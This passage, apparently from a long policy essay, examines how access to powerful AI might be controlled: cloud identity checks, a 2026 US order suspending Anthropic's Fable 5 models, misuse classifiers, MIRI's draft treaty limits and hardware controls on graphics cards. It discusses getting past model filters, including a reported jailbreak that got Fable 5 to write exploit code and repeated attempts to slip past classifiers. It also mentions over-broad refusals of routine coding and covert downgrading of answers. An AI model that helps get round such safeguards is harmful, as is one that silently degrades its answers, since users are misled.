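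| Cloud Security Act | those suspected of misuse | none, reports are voluntary | covered if the company suspects them |
| November 2026 rule | companies from embargoed countries | about 760 H100s | not covered |

Only the 2024 identity checks would routinely have affected someone renting a few chips, and an American could have avoided them. The checks would have identified foreign customers to the government without showing what they were doing.

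### The June 2026 licence order

Checks on hosted models were tested in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everybody.

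The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's filters. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the letter's legal grounds as a power to control new technologies essential to national security and a rule meant to keep exports from reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

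Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and revealed no capability unique to Fable 5. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, so a foreigner whom the order barred from Fable 5 could have downloaded a substitute. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear process set out in statute.

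Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching these conclusions, and it tested only the technique that Amazon had reported. The company thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which is a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. For Fable 5, that would give users access to hacking skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Some commentators quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) thought the company had invited the order by advertising those dangers. The government had reason to worry about this risk, but it acted on weak evidence.

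On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The permission included foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. According to DW, Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

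It is unclear whether the department had the authority to issue the order. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that using software over the internet is not an export. Mayer Brown also points out that the Remote Access Security Act would be largely unnecessary if the department already had this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the order less than three weeks after issuing it.

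The case shows how hard it is to sort users by nationality. A payment card or internet address may indicate a country, but not citizenship. One business account may serve thousands of employees from dozens of countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many requests come from other software, including autonomous agents, not from a person logging in. The second letter was easier to comply with because it named organisations and allowed their foreign staff access, so nobody had to check each user's citizenship.

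With more notice, Anthropic could probably have checked users' passports before giving them access. But nationality is a poor predictor of who is dangerous. An American planning an attack would have passed the check, and the order shut out all of Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who worked on its safeguards.

### Stronger functions for trusted users

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example of tiered access, in which a company gives trusted customers functions that it withholds from the public. Tiered access suits hacking functions because defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, and often differ only in what they do next. An electricity company can show that it has a network to protect, but a private person usually can't prove their intentions to a distant company, so they get the public version.

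That version depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and answer. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards cover hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. If a request looks risky, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Users still get help with most ordinary work, so a false alarm disrupts their work less than closing their account would.

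OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after it became the first model the company rated "critical" for hacking ability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full functions to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access and loosen some safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

Partner lists have weaknesses too. An employee of a trusted organisation may be careless or dishonest, and each partner adds accounts that somebody could steal. A short list is easier to supervise but leaves out many of the people who repair software, including volunteers and small firms. The right length probably changes as other models catch up.

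### Wrong refusals and misuse that companies caught

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. A user who got past the filters would then be more likely to reach harmless material than anything dangerous. Many users complained that the filters were too broad, and the new classifier made the problem worse for people doing routine coding and debugging. Neither of Anthropic's posts about the June order gives the proportion of requests wrongly blocked, so outsiders can't tell how much the filters hindered harmless use.

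At first, Anthropic's distillation safeguards sent suspicious requests to the weaker model without telling the user. This was worse than an ordinary refusal, because a scientist who unknowingly receives weaker answers may draw false conclusions from them and can't appeal the decision. Secrecy does have a benefit, since telling people that a filter has caught them helps them try again. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic made the switch visible within two days of the launch.

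Filters also need account monitoring because a user can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer may be of little use. Still, 100 blocked requests from one account make an obvious pattern, and the company can close the account before the user gets much further. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to look for such patterns, and it admits that this policy hurts it with customers.

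Most of what the public knows about successful monitoring comes from the companies themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, it described a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic took ten days to trace the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

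These cases show that monitoring can stop a long campaign, but in both, the attackers had broken into organisations before Anthropic stopped them. The two cases can't show what share of misuse the company catches, because nobody can count the cases it misses. If someone needs only one answer, such as a missing step in making a weapon, detection the next day might be too late. The company could still tell the police who the customer was, if the name on the account was real.

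### When the person no longer needs an account

As long as the strongest models are available only through a company, these checks are a real obstacle for one person. The person has to get past the filters repeatedly without attracting attention, and the company can improve the filters whenever someone finds a weakness. A developer has much less control over a model that people have downloaded. The checks probably work best against people who are careless or in a hurry.

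A patient person could wait for open models to catch up. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so by that estimate an open model with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. A version small enough for a gaming card would probably take longer, but the person could rent chips instead. For $10,000, they could rent eight H100s for about 17 days, which would be enough to run a very large open model.

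The person would then be renting from the kind of company that knows least about what its customers do. It would know only that a customer had rented eight chips for a couple of weeks, an order like thousands of others. The person could remove the model's refusals, and nobody would read the requests. Identity checks might help the police afterwards, but they would not stop the person unless the company already had a reason to be suspicious.

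Checks on hosted models may delay that moment slightly, because limits on distillation could make it harder for developers of open models to catch up. But those limits would have to work against companies that use many accounts, and they can't stop another developer from reaching the same level independently.

### Objections about privacy and power

Inspecting cloud customers' work would expose medical records and trade secrets as well as dangerous projects. Heim and colleagues argue that large training runs can be found from billing and technical records that companies already hold, and they want to limit the checks to a few very large customers. This approach works well for those customers but not for a person renting eight chips. The records don't distinguish that person from other customers, so finding them would require inspecting customers' work, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

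A company that hosts a model already has its users' conversations, and the dispute is over how long it keeps them and who may read them. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and thieves and governments would value a store of those conversations. A short retention period limits how much they could obtain but gives investigators less time to connect requests made weeks apart. Keeping only the conversations that a filter flags would protect most users but would lose evidence of attacks that the filter missed.

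The Stimson Center is more worried about power, arguing that gated releases and export controls leave a few companies and American agencies to decide who may use the best models. Critics could point to the June order, which some observers saw as punishment for Anthropic. The company was already in a dispute with the government because it had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. No public evidence settles whether the order was punishment. Foreign governments also learned from it that Washington could, within hours, cut off a model their citizens relied on.

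A law that required published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would answer part of this objection. Judge Fletcher demanded similar protections for speech in the encryption case. Such a law wouldn't by itself restrain a company that refuses a customer on its own initiative, as the hidden distillation limits showed. Lawmakers could require companies to tell users about any restrictions placed on them and to let outside auditors check how often refusals are wrong.

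The Stimson Center argues that effort is better spent on making computer systems harder to attack, since open models will catch up anyway. But restricting access can also give people time to fix flaws, as Heim and Pilz argue. Anthropic first gave Mythos to companies that run important infrastructure for that purpose, and the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right in that case. The benefit of the delay depends on how many flaws people fix in the meantime, but the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

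## A proposed treaty limit of sixteen data-centre chips

The strongest models that one person can run at home come from companies, and none of the laws described so far stops a company from training a stronger one. In November 2025, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky wrote his 2006 chapter under the institute's earlier name, published a draft treaty that would stop companies from doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

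Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a system would cause human extinction if built with methods like today's. Scher and colleagues take this danger seriously and think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They accept that no government is ready to sign, and suggest smaller steps that could lead to the full treaty. Their plan is probably the strictest anyone has worked out in detail, and its exact limits make it possible to check what one person could still do under it.

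### Limits on training runs

The draft sets three limits on the total FLOP used in training. The times in the table assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, as before.

| Training run | What the draft requires | Time to reach the limit on 16 H100s | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 10²² FLOP | a report and approval by inspectors | 18 days | 3.8 years |
| over 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the treaty | a ban | 6 months | 38 years |
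| over 10²⁴ FLOP | a ban | 5 years | 380 years |

Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to give the coalition's technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, on site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the cap.

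The reporting rule formally applies to some hobbyists. Five RTX 5090s, which cost about $10,000 in total, would reach the threshold of 10²² FLOP in nine months. Scher and colleagues think hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, which seems right. But no inspector monitors these cards, so if someone crossed the threshold on purpose, the rule would depend on that person reporting the run.

The treaty would include the 10²³ FLOP limit because many strong models are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from running those with open weights, so they would limit only how much people can modify them. Hobbyists could still fine-tune models at home, since ordinary fine-tuning takes far less than 10²³ FLOP.

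According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, nobody knows how much training compute a dangerous model would need, and MIRI chose its limits with that uncertainty in mind. The cap is about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the better models of its time, and about a seventh of what Alibaba used for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which fits on a gaming card. People who rely on downloaded models would therefore notice the cap, even though it would never affect their own training. They could keep every model they had, but companies could not release new ones trained with as much compute as that Qwen3 model.

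### Where the number sixteen comes from

To enforce a cap on FLOP, governments need to know who has enough chips to exceed it. Under the draft, any group of connected chips faster than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Chips in the same building count as connected. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners of such clusters would keep their chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

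In a year, sixteen H100s supply:

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

At that rate, the chips take five years to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate only two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. The draft treaty counts each 8-bit operation as a whole FLOP, so chips using the faster arithmetic reach the cap sooner. Scher and colleagues call a two-year run "somewhat impractical".

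That may be too optimistic. Developers today avoid very long training runs partly because better chips and methods would make the model outdated before it was finished. A treaty that halted progress in both would remove that reason, and a patient group might be willing to train a model for two years.

The limit also weakens as methods improve. If training became ten times more efficient, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²³, and sixteen H100s could train it in six months, or in about ten weeks on the drafters' assumptions. The treaty wouldn't ban the run, which would be far below the cap, but the developer would still need the inspectors' approval. To restore the five-year training time, the coalition would have to cut the hardware limit from 16 H100s to 1.6, or about eight RTX 5090s.

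Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the FLOP limits or the chip limit for 30 days in an emergency. Keeping the change after that would require approval from the coalition's Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto it. The technical body would also test new models to see whether the limits were still low enough. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible lower chip limit, the number Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest in their book.

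The lower the limit, the harder it is to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They admit that even a limit of sixteen is likely to be challenging to enforce, and that they chose it partly because anything lower would be harder still.

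### How the draft treats gaming cards

The drafters want to leave ordinary households alone, and write that nobody would cross the limit by having a few old games consoles at home. But their definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other purposes if people can use it effectively for AI, which seems to cover a modern gaming card.

The number of RTX 5090 cards a person could own depends on which part of the draft's definition applies. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or as a "total processing performance" of 15,840, a measure that American export controls on chips also use. Under the first definition, an RTX 5090 is about a fifth of an H100, so the limit is 75 cards. The second definition counts the card's speed with 4-bit numbers. The card does 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations a second without skipping any, and multiplying by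 four bits gives a score of about 6,700. This is more than two-fifths of an H100's score, so the limit falls to 37 cards.

At the launch price, 37 cards cost $74,000 and 75 cost $150,000. A person with $10,000 can buy five, so the limit does not restrict consumer-scale hardware under either definition. MIRI says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That is about right for the best gaming cards, but an ordinary laptop is much slower.

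The treaty would also require governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone assembles a large cluster from loose chips. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every chip because they expect few loose ones to remain after governments have catalogued the large clusters. That seems plausible for H100s, which few individuals own, but not for gaming cards, which millions of people have.

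### The argument for sixty-four chips

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader argued that sixteen was too low. The largest training runs by then took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and sixteen H100s at 50 per cent utilisation would need nearly 2,000 years to do that much. Those runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, so the reader thought it would be enough to keep unmonitored groups about 50 years away from repeating them. Allowing for methods to become ten times better, the reader arrived at:

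16 × 2,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 50 = 64 H100s

One of the drafters replied that the treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the reader's figure, and that 8-bit arithmetic would double the chips' speed. Under the drafters' assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the cap in six months.

The reader wants the limit to stop an unmonitored group from matching today's frontier, whereas the drafters want a wide margin in case methods improve despite the treaty. If efficiency keeps rising threefold a year, the reader's tenfold allowance lasts about two years, not 50. Tenfold may be plenty if the treaty stops most research into better methods, so the case for 64 chips depends on how well the research ban works.

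Another commenter thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence with the right methods. One RTX 5090 could do that much computation in two weeks. The commenter concluded that nobody could enforce a limit that low, so a plan shouldn't depend on it. On that view, neither a 16-chip nor a 64-chip limit would protect anyone once the methods were known.

### Why the drafters would restrict research

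Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their proposed treaty does so because AI improves through better methods as well as more computing, so a treaty that limited only computing would lose its effect over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of sixteen H100s would shrink to a fifth of one H100 after four years, slightly less than a single RTX 5090.

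They write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous in this way. They aren't sure anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked. Their plan would restrict a fairly small number of researchers instead of monitoring everyone who owns a computer.

The restrictions would cover methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, better AI chips, and better ways of making chips. The technical body would classify each kind of research as either banned or controlled, meaning monitored by officials. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases or modelling the climate, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues also say the coalition might later restrict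 research into consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.

A steady threefold improvement would give governments time to react, but Scher and colleagues worry more about a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Such a discovery doesn't require a giant data centre. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their largest model on eight graphics chips in three and a half days. Sixteen H100s are far more powerful than those eight chips, so the proposed limit could not have prevented the discovery.

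Progress in chips is easier to control because it needs factories. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Under the treaty, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

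### Objections about freedom

*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a critique of earlier proposals, accepts that governments can limit hardware without seriously violating individual rights. It objects to limits on software and publishing because enforcing them would require extensive surveillance and control of engineers and researchers.

This critic could object to much in the MIRI draft. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, and governments would track their employment. Auditors from both countries would work inside some organisations. Researchers in a third country would have to answer to two foreign governments they had no part in electing. In the United States, the ban on publishing would also face the free-speech problems already discussed for algorithms.

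The exception for narrow research would also be hard to apply. A better way to train a protein model might work for general models too, and the researcher might not know until somebody tried it. An official who had to decide beforehand would have good reason to refuse, since permitting a dangerous method would look much worse than delaying a useful one.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because whoever first builds a superintelligence that obeys them could dominate everybody else, and as few as one to ten people might control it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. People who doubt that it is coming would see a definite loss of freedom now in exchange for protection from a tyranny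 that may never exist.

### Doubts about enforcement

The research ban is easiest to enforce while few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work unnoticed on a completely different approach to AI.

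The treaty would offer asylum and protection from retaliation to people who report violations. This could work well against a secret laboratory, where any of several hundred employees might talk, but a person working alone has no colleagues to report them.

International inspections also have a weakness, because the United States and China could each block them on their own soil. The coalition could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed. The treaty would therefore also let both countries use their own spies and satellites, and would forbid either from interfering with the other's. If one country still cheated, the other could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facility. That threat might deter a government from building a secret data centre, but it would not deter a person using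 a graphics card at home.

### Whether the danger justifies the cost

The losses would be large even if everyone obeyed. The drafters acknowledge that the world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that industry and investors would lose money. People could keep using existing models, so they would lose less than under a ban on AI. But if a later model would have helped find a cure for a disease, patients would wait longer for the cure.

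Much of the case for accepting these drawbacks rests on the 10 per cent figure, which comes from expert opinion, not measurement. In a 2023 survey that the drafters cite, 38 per cent of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Critics can fairly say that nobody knows how to estimate this. But showing that the figure is much lower wouldn't be enough to defeat the case, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means an expected loss of eight million lives in a world of eight billion. A critic would also need to show that the treaty would fail to prevent much of the danger, or that it would create dangers of its own. Unless those questions are weighed too, the drafters' reasoning could justify almost anything, as Judge Warren's could in the hydrogen bomb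 case.

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a less strict plan, known as Plan A, in a scenario where the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends Plan A and compares its rules on chips with American rules on addictive medicines. Those rules require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients, but most people hardly notice. He expects Plan A to make chips slightly more expensive and the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated, without requiring anyone to license a laptop.

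Alexander concedes that the plan would take away some freedom, since it would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Some people find the danger too speculative to justify this, and he answers that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A until the danger is much clearer. Scher and colleagues think waiting is a mistake, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and governments may find out only after a company has trained it.

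The comparison with medicines works better for Plan A than for MIRI's draft, because Plan A leaves researchers free to publish. It would also require companies to publish the methods behind their models, so that no single company or country could get far ahead. MIRI's draft would ban the publication of many of the same methods. Publishing them makes it harder for a few companies to hold all the power, but it also gives a person at home part of what they need to build a capable AI, and no limit on data centres can take that knowledge away.

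### Why it is easier to restrain training than inference

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, one of the drafters, explains the case for acting early in more detail. He asks which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later agreed they had to. His answer depends heavily on the difference in the number of chips needed for training and inference. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running it takes only a few.

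The sixteen-chip limit restricts training a model more than running one. Sixteen H100s would need years to train a model at the cap, but they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1,000 gigabytes. A group could therefore run one of the strongest open models without coming under the treaty's monitoring. To prevent this, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips or check how people use the chips.

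Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose control. He classes these five as almost impossible to reverse:

- continued progress in algorithms
- a new approach to AI that needs far less training compute, or large gains from longer reasoning
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of an AI that can survive and spread without human help

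He considers it difficult, but not nearly impossible, to recover from the spread of untracked chips. Governments can search for and seize hardware, which they can't do with knowledge of a method. A political refusal to allow inspections is even easier to reverse, because leaders can change their minds.

Merely developing a dangerous model is on the list because, Barnett argues, a company that deleted its model could never prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. Developers store many copies on many different chips during training, and someone may have taken one before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Governments would therefore have to monitor the developer's use of its chips indefinitely.

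But Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is very broad. It includes any model that could greatly help to build a dangerous successor, and any that somebody could modify into a dangerous one. There is no agreed test for either. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously meet such a standard, but that was before Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking abilities. If a model that meets Barnett's definition is already public, a cap on training is too late to contain it, though it could still prevent worse ones.

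Barnett also warns that training spread over many small sites could undermine a limit on the size of each one. If algorithmic progress continues unchecked, he expects that governing AI through computing power will probably become infeasible at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, a leading advocate of limits on computing, therefore agrees that they would fail in the case that worried Wiblin, and he wants to keep that case from arising.

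He advises governments to find existing chips, limit chip production to a few producers and build reliable ways to monitor data centres. He would also discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent instead. That would keep the hardware in places that governments can find, but university laboratories and small companies would lose some privacy and independence.

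### Whether a halt could buy decades

Some supporters of a halt think even home computers could stay harmless for a very long time. One of them argued in an online debate that chips and algorithms improve only because people work on them, so governments could stop that work if home computers were about to become dangerous. This person expected the problem to be more than 100 years away if algorithms stopped improving. An opponent thought it more likely that, in 10 to 15 years, equipment too small to count as a data centre would be able to train models better than today's best.

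The two estimates differ mainly because they assume different rates of progress. One RTX 5090 running for a year falls short of the treaty's 10²⁴ cap by a factor of about 380. The table shows how long improvements in hardware and methods would take to close that gap.

| Combined yearly improvement | Years until one card can do the equivalent in a year |
|---|---|
| threefold | 5.4 |
| twofold | 8.6 |
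| 1.3-fold, if only hardware improves | 23 |
| 1.1-fold | 62 |
| none | never |

The drafters expect models below the cap to be safe with current methods, so these figures show how long a home computer would stay within their margin of safety, not when it would become dangerous. A halt would gain two decades only if it kept the combined improvement in chips and methods below about 35 per cent a year. If only chip progress stopped, better methods could still close the gap within ten years. Stopping only the research on methods would gain about 23 years if chips kept improving at their present rate.

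There is some evidence that the two kinds of progress are connected. Large experiments help researchers find better methods, so limits on chips should slow research on algorithms too. One person tested this with the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development. With one forecaster's assumptions, the model predicts that AI will be able to automate coding in 2030. If computing for research and training stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If it stops growing two years later, the delay is only about a year. These dates depend on guesses about how research works, but they are consistent with Barnett's view that a halt loses much of its value if governments wait.

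Nuclear history gives less reason to think that basic research can be stopped. Inspectors watch for anyone enriching uranium, but since the 1970s scientists have been free to study and publish much of the laser physics that might one day make enrichment easier. Cheap laser enrichment hasn't arrived, perhaps more because the physics is difficult than because of any control. A ban on AI research would have to intervene at an earlier stage, because someone who finds an efficient training method doesn't then need anything as scarce as uranium.

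Supporters of a halt reply that independent researchers are unlikely to make such a discovery soon without large-scale investment, and that a strong social stigma would keep most talented people away from the subject. Research on efficiency partly supports them, because much of the past gain came from changes that helped most in large training runs. But if Byrnes is right that one gaming card could run a brain-like algorithm, a single theoretical discovery could make all the dates in the table irrelevant.

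## Limiting and detecting consumer graphics cards

If someone found a method that needed only one gaming card, a government that wanted to stop people using it would have to restrict the cards or find the people misusing them. NVIDIA and the US government have both restricted gaming cards before, for other reasons. American police have also spent decades using homes' heat and electricity use to look for cannabis grown indoors under lamps.

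### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn money by having computers repeat one calculation many times. In early 2021, gaming cards were very good at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and miners bought so many that gamers struggled to find any. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at half speed, to make the card less attractive to miners. The card's driver, the software that operates it, detected Ethereum's calculation and slowed it down without affecting games.

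NVIDIA offered miners a separate line of cards, but these were a poor substitute for unrestricted gaming cards. Figures in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* show that an unrestricted RTX 3080 mined 14 per cent faster than the best of the new cards and used 30 per cent less power. Miners therefore had a strong reason to get around the limit.

Before the launch, an NVIDIA spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its built-in software prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. About three weeks after the card went on sale, NVIDIA accidentally removed the limiter itself. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that the company's driver for developers contained internal code that switched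 the limit off in some configurations. A later driver restored the limit, but people who already had the card and the faulty driver could decline the update.

NVIDIA then extended the limiter to more powerful cards, but only newly made ones, as Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* explains. Mining programs recovered part of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. Earlier that year, hackers who had stolen files from NVIDIA demanded that it remove the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and NVIDIA dropped the limiter that autumn.

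The limiter slowed miners down for about a year, which is useful if a delay is enough. Limiting AI would be harder, because the limiter had to recognise only one fixed calculation that no game performs, whereas AI models come in many designs and use much the same arithmetic as games. And once one skilled programmer had found a workaround, every miner could download it.

### The export rule that caught the RTX 4090

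The US government's restriction was meant to keep AI chips out of China. Its first version, from October 2022, covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Gaming cards lack such fast links, so they were exempt. In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link requirement, and NVIDIA's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, was fast enough to be restricted.

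The test uses total processing performance, the score that also appears in the draft AI treaty. The RTX 4090 does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is:

661 × 8 ≈ 5,290

US export rules set a total processing performance limit of 4,800 for chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 exceeded it by a tenth, so exporters needed clearance from the US government to send the card to China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Chinese buyers rushed to buy the cards before the rule took effect, and some workshops rebuilt them to fit into servers.

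NVIDIA responded with a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has about 11 per cent fewer processing units and a score of about 4,700. When the RTX 5090 came out in 2025 with a score of about 6,700, the company again made a reduced version. The RTX 5090 D scored about 4,750 but kept the full card's 32 gigabytes of memory and its memory speed.

This reduction hardly affected people running downloaded models. The RTX 5090 D had the same memory speed as the full card, so it could generate text about as fast, at up to 105 tokens a second with a 17-gigabyte model. The lower score mainly slowed training and the reading of long prompts. In 2025, the US also began to restrict some chips by memory speed, and NVIDIA replaced the card with the RTX 5090 D V2, which has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads 1.34 terabytes a second. The V2 is still useful for running AI at home, but its maximum speed with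 the same model is about 79 tokens a second, and the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters, down from about 40 billion.

The 4,800 limit for gaming cards doesn't seem to have changed by late 2026. In January 2026, the department stopped presuming it would refuse some applications to send China chips scoring below 21,000 and began considering them case by case. This made approval more likely for some chips, but exporters still had to apply.

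The rule depends on where a card is going. Someone in Ohio or Manchester can buy five RTX 5090s without any government's permission. This makes sense for a policy about military competition with China, but it does nothing to stop a dangerous person in a country where the cards are sold openly.

### Controls built into the chip

Restrictions built into a card could also limit how it is used after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware controls by how close they are to use. It deals with data-centre chips, but its location checks, workload limits and expiring licences could in principle apply to gaming cards.

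A location check is the closest to being ready. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server can't exceed:

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. One estimate is that a network of several dozen would cost under $1 million over several years. Location checks could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, but not what someone in the United States is doing with a card at home.

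Limits on workload take two main forms. One would slow a chip's links to chips outside an approved group to less than a gigabyte a second, so that nobody could join thousands of them for a large training run. This would not affect a person with one card. The other would count the operations a chip performs and stop it at a set total. The H100 already has such counters, but they are meant to help programmers find faults, so they do little to stop an owner from altering the count. Even with an accurate count, it would be hard to tell a year of training on a gaming card from a year of heavy gaming.

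A licence that expires would be more powerful, because governments could refuse to renew it for a card they had reason to worry about. In one design, thousands of tiny security circuits on the chip each hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip fails unless someone with the right key renews the allowances. In another, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its speed, so a year's training would take a century.

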